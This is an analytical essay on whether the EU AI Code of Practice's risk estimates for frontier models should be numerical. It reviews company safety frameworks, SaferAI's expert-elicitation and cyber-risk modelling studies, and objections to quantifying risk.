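Frameworks published before the Code took effect contain almost no estimates. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, graded the Frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. None of the twelve published probability or severity scores for its risks. Only Meta and xAI published concrete threat scenarios or causal pathways. In one of Meta's scenarios, a model carries out an entire attack on a well-protected company network, for instance to hold it to ransom. Meta scored highest for risk modelling and is the one company that refused to sign the Code.

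The companies mostly relied on capability thresholds and verbal descriptions. All twelve scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk they would tolerate. Stelling and colleagues found that thresholds often used terms such as "severe" without measurable conditions. xAI's draft Framework included specific capability thresholds, but the company removed them from the final version of August 2025. By then, xAI had released Grok 4, whose results on cyber evaluations exceeded the thresholds in the draft.

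This baseline has two limits. Stelling and colleagues looked only at Frameworks, not at reports on individual models, where the Code puts the estimates. Some of the Frameworks were also older than the final Code. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025), which compares the Code's measures with company policies, lists an OpenAI Framework from April 2025 and an Anthropic one from May.

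Companies have published more since then. In December 2025 Anthropic released a Frontier Compliance Framework, written for a Californian law that also requires such documents. Anthropic says the framework sets out a tiered system for evaluating capabilities in cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, and sabotage and loss of control. The company's risk report of February 2026 is closer to a Model Report. In about a hundred pages, Anthropic evaluates how far its systems pose catastrophic risk and describes how it monitors and secures them. One appendix is redacted in the public version.

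Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all published or updated fuller Frameworks by July 2026, but that these still sometimes lacked quantitative thresholds, independent audits and clear rules about who decides. Signatories may be giving the AI Office much better estimates in private, but outsiders can't check this unless the companies choose to publish them.

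## Should the estimates be numbers?

A provider can satisfy Measure 3.4 by describing a risk as "unlikely" and "high impact". Risk specialists disagree about whether such words are enough. The people who argue hardest for numbers work at SaferAI, which advises governments and AI companies on risk management. Its researchers also ran the main studies of whether numerical estimates are feasible, so much of the evidence comes from one side of the dispute.

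### The case for numbers

SaferAI's argument has four premises:

1. Whether a risk is acceptable depends on how probable and how severe the harm is.
2. Capability thresholds measure neither.
3. People can compare, check and correct numbers more easily than words.
4. Other hazardous industries rely on numbers.

The AI Act supports the premise about acceptability, since it defines risk by probability and severity. In *The EU Code of Practice*, SaferAI's founder, Campos (2025), gives an example of the answer he would like from a provider, which is that with certain safeguards and a certain level of capability, there might be a 1 to 10 percent chance of someone misusing the model to kill more than a thousand people. A government can decide whether to accept those odds, which is hard to do when the risk is only described as "moderate".

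Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* that companies using capability thresholds mistake test scores, which are inputs to a risk model, for its output. SaferAI's post *Quantitative AI risk assessment* adds that thresholds expressed in words are easy to reinterpret when they become inconvenient. Its example is an OpenAI threshold that a model reaches if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known biological or chemical threats. Two evaluators could look at the same test results and disagree about whether the assistance was meaningful.

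So far this only shows that a provider has to estimate harm. The provider could do that in words, such as "unlikely but catastrophic", so the case for numbers depends on the other two premises.

Murray and colleagues point out in their methodology paper that a forecast of "significantly" more damage is very hard to prove wrong. But if a model predicts a tenfold increase and the next year's losses look normal, someone can go back and find the mistake. Numbers also let a critic dispute one assumption at a time. In the hospital example, a security expert could accept the number of attacks but reject the 4 percent success rate.

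SaferAI cites nuclear power most often as a precedent. American regulators originally argued that physical barriers would contain even the worst reactor accident. In 1966 experts recognised that a meltdown could breach the barriers, so regulators had to argue instead that severe accidents were improbable enough, which required estimating probabilities. The first large study, WASH-1400, drew intense criticism when it appeared in 1975, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission partly rejected it in 1979. But the study had found that seemingly minor events contributed most to the risk, and the Three Mile Island accident began with such events. The commission now uses a benchmark of less than one case of core damage per 10,000 reactor-years.

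This precedent is weaker than it looks. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, note that nuclear and aerospace engineers can specify in advance most of the ways their systems fail. Nobody can do that for a general-purpose model that millions of people use for whatever they like. I take WASH-1400 as a reason to start estimating early and to be wary of the first results.

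### Using estimates to set capability thresholds

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, take a position between SaferAI's and the companies' current practice. They think limits on risk are better in principle than limits on capability, but that risk estimates are too unreliable to decide a release. They recommend that a company:

1. define how much risk it will accept, for instance that a model must not raise the chance of a certain amount of cybercrime damage by more than a certain number of percentage points;
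2. use risk models to work out which capabilities would push the risk past that limit;
3. rely mainly on tests for those capabilities when it makes decisions.

Suppose the hospital provider will accept up to a 5 percent chance of a crisis each year. With 120 attempts a year and a 1 percent escalation rate, the risk reaches that limit when about 4.3 percent of attempts succeed. The provider would work out which test result corresponds to that success rate and start the tier below that result. After that, its release decisions would depend mostly on the test.

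Koessler and colleagues want estimates to inform these decisions without determining them. A company could keep a capability threshold despite an unfavorable estimate if it had good reasons to distrust it. Exceeding a risk limit could also oblige the company to notify its board or a regulator, or to run more tests. Koessler and colleagues would rely more on estimates as the methods improve.

The final Code comes close to this with its capability-based tiers, perhaps partly because Anderljung was one of its vice-chairs. But it doesn't require a provider to set a limit on probability and severity in advance. Koessler and colleagues consider that step important because companies have strong incentives to decide, once they have the results, that the risk is acceptable.

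### What happened when experts tried

*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes a small pilot that SaferAI published in March 2025. The pilot covered the step of an attack on a large American company in which criminals develop and deploy malware. The researchers showed cybersecurity experts five tasks from Cybench, a benchmark of 40 hacking challenges. For each task, the experts estimated the criminals' chance of success if that was the hardest task their AI model could solve.

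The researchers invited twenty experts. Seven answered all the questions, and the researchers excluded two of them for misunderstanding what they had to estimate. Professional forecasters had already put the chance of success without AI at 25 percent. The experts thought that the models of the time raised it to 30–35 percent, and that a model able to solve the hardest challenges would raise it to 40–65 percent.

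That last range is wide mainly because the experts worked in two groups, which came to different conclusions. These are their final estimates for the three hardest tasks:

| Fastest human team's time on the task | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 hours 3 minutes | 32–45% | 30% |
| 4 hours 4 minutes | 55–60% | 33% |
| 5 hours 30 minutes | 70–75% | 38% |

Group A reasoned that many criminal gangs have limited technical skills, so a model that could solve such hard problems would help them a lot. Group B thought that real malware development was much messier than an isolated challenge. More challenges of the same kind wouldn't settle the disagreement, because it was about what the challenges prove. The groups may also have differed partly because the members of each discussed their answers before finalising them.

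Disagreement like this matters a great deal in a risk model because expected damage is calculated by multiplying the success rate by other factors. If one group's estimate of the success rate is almost double the other's, its estimate of the expected damage is almost double too.

SaferAI's larger study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, December 2025), modelled nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. For each kind, it estimated the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker, the chance of success and the damage. It made these estimates for attackers without AI, with the best AI of the time, and with a hypothetical model that could solve every task in the two benchmarks it used.

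Human experts estimated the effect of AI in only one of the nine scenarios, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies. The researchers approached 43 experts, and nine agreed to take part. Each had to make 50 estimates, with ranges and reasons, then revise them after a discussion. The process took eight weeks and cost $10,000, according to *Quantitative AI risk assessment*. A company that trains frontier models can easily afford this, but the experts' time may be harder to get.

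For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five different cybersecurity experts. They compared its answers with the humans' on the ransomware scenario. The model's probability estimates were within 6 percent of the humans' on average, but its estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70 percent lower. These gaps compounded, so the humans' estimate of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times the model's.

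In the hospital example, the uplift was easier to estimate than the absolute risk because the model did not affect the most uncertain factor. In the ransomware scenario, the experts thought AI would change the number of attackers and the damage as well as the success rate, so the uplift was also very uncertain.

AI increased the risk in seven of the nine scenarios. In the other two, AI appeared to reduce the risk, partly because the simulated experts gave narrower ranges than the baseline. The narrower ranges excluded some of the worst outcomes, which lowered the average. One cybersecurity expert reviewed the simulated estimates for implausible values, but nobody has yet checked the models against real incidents. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

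The results for "current" AI are also out of date, because they describe the models of October 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, solved about 20 percent of Cybench, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had reached 55–60 percent by the time of the study. Once AI models can solve a whole benchmark, a risk model built on it can no longer distinguish a dangerous AI model from a far more dangerous one.

A much larger survey, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), asked 272 experts to estimate how likely each AI risk was to cause each level of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over five years. It did not use benchmarks. For harms that are hard to value in money, such as damage to democratic norms, it described the levels in words. A provider might use this format to estimate the risk of harmful manipulation. But the survey covers AI in general, so its results could only serve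 as background to an estimate for a particular model.

### Objections and replies

**There are no base rates for unprecedented harms.** Koessler and colleagues regard the difficulty of estimating AI risks as the main argument against risk thresholds, and the lack of past incidents is a large part of that difficulty. SaferAI replies that nuclear regulators also rely on expert judgement when they lack data. However, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that the limits of expert judgement for frontier AI remain underexplored.

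The objection is strongest for loss of control, where SaferAI says in the comments under its post that it is pursuing a more qualitative approach. Even the rarity of biological attacks is useful evidence, because it puts an upper bound on how common they can be. Baselines may also get worse with time. Jackson and colleagues expect that as criminals adopt AI, it will become harder to find out how often attacks succeed without it.

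**Adversaries and defenders adapt.** In the same comments, a reader called Fabien objects that SaferAI's models leave out the reactions that matter most. If attacks become very profitable, more criminals will launch them, and if losses mount, companies will spend more on defence. The hospital table has the same flaw, because it doubles the success rate and assumes that the hospitals do nothing in response. Fabien would rather show experts the model and ask them to estimate the total damage directly, since they could take such reactions into account.

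SaferAI answers that experts find narrow questions easier, and that experts who estimate a total may each have a different scenario in mind. Fabien responds that if they agree on every step and still disagree about the total, the risk model fails to capture their disagreement. SaferAI concedes that its models' biggest drawback is probably that they are static, and hopes to try both approaches. Trying both seems right, because if the experts' direct estimate is far from the calculated one, the provider learns that its model omits something important.

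**Benchmark scores don't translate into real-world harm.** Group B in the pilot made this objection, and the 22 experts at Jackson and colleagues' workshop broadly agreed that evaluators should tailor benchmarks to specific scenarios. Evaluators can get better evidence by testing models on simulated company networks, or by running uplift studies that compare people's success with and without AI. But uplift studies are expensive, they can only cover models that already exist, and nobody can run a realistic one with a state's best hackers.

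**Numbers look more precise than they are.** Touzet and colleagues, who favour numbers, warn that people give them too much weight even when their accuracy is doubtful. The 4.7 percent in the hospital example looks exact, but plausible escalation rates give anything from 1 to 21 percent. Reporting the range would help, because "between 1 and 21 percent" shows the uncertainty much more clearly than "unlikely" does.

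Ranges can also be too narrow. Most current risk models assume their inputs are independent, which Jackson and colleagues say is rarely justified. Dropping the assumption takes a lot of work, because a model with five inputs has ten pairs that might be related, and one with ten inputs has 45.

A number can also mislead if it's unclear what it measures. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) points out that the probability of harm in a single interaction can be tiny while the probability of some harm during the year is high. For example, if one chat in ten million gives a criminal decisive help, a service with a billion chats a year will help about a hundred criminals. A provider could truthfully report either figure. Verbal estimates have the same problem, but readers can spot it more easily in a number because they will ask what the percentage is a percentage of.

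**Companies would be estimating their own risks.** Koessler and colleagues worry that a company could exploit the uncertainty to get the result it wants, and that a number would make that result look more credible. They suggest that regulators check the estimates or require companies to involve outside assessors. A company could also split the question between assessors, so that one might estimate the chance that terrorists acquire a pathogen and another the chance that they succeed in releasing it. Neither could then easily steer the combined estimate.

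The Code requires independent external evaluators only for tests of the model, so a provider can have outsiders run the tests and still make the estimate itself. But the objection about self-interest applies to any estimate by a company, whether in words or numbers, and a company can change "moderate" to "low" without leaving any arithmetic for the AI Office to check.

The objections are good reasons not to base a release decision on a number alone. They are weaker reasons to replace numbers with words, since most of them apply to words too. Loss of control is the exception, because a provider may know so little about the risk that a percentage would add nothing to a careful description.

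### Does "state of the art" require numbers?

Measure 3.4 expressly allows qualitative estimates, but it requires methods that are at least state of the art. The glossary defines that term, contrary to what Jackson and colleagues write, and places it at the forefront of research, beyond best practice. But the glossary doesn't name any methods, and Jackson and colleagues report that there is no consensus about which ones qualify. *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) similarly criticizes the Code for giving too little practical guidance on turning its requirements into working risk management.

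On one reading, the duty tightens as quantitative methods mature. Campos said in August 2025 that the Code allows semi-quantitative estimates "at first", and that the AI Office will occasionally update what counts as state of the art. As research advances, a method that is acceptable today might not be in three years. If quantitative cyber models become reliable, a provider that still relies on its staff's general impression would be behind the forefront of research and therefore in breach, even though the Code permits the format of its estimates.

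The opposite reading is that the express permission for qualitative estimates prevails. The permission has no expiry date, and "at first" is Campos's interpretation. Lawyers generally prefer a specific provision to a general one, and the permission would be pointless if "state of the art" eventually ruled out qualitative estimates. The drafting history also supports this reading, because the third draft stated a preference for numbers and the drafters removed it. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* notes that risk management standards also accept qualitative, semi-quantitative and quantitative measures, depending on the context.

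The two requirements can be reconciled, because one covers how a provider reaches its estimate and the other covers how it expresses it. A provider could report a risk as "unlikely" after building a detailed quantitative model or after a ten-minute conversation. The Code permits the word in both cases, but only a provider that built the model could plausibly claim to have used a state-of-the-art method. On this reading, which seems the best one, the duty to use such a method can become stricter without the report ever having to include numbers.

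The AI Office would struggle to insist on a quantitative method today, because the leading method's developers advise against basing decisions on its exact numbers. It could more easily ask a provider to show the steps in its reasoning, state its baseline, consult several experts and record where they disagreed. Cyber offence is the most likely area for it to start asking for more than this, because published risk models already exist there and a provider that ignores them will have to explain why.
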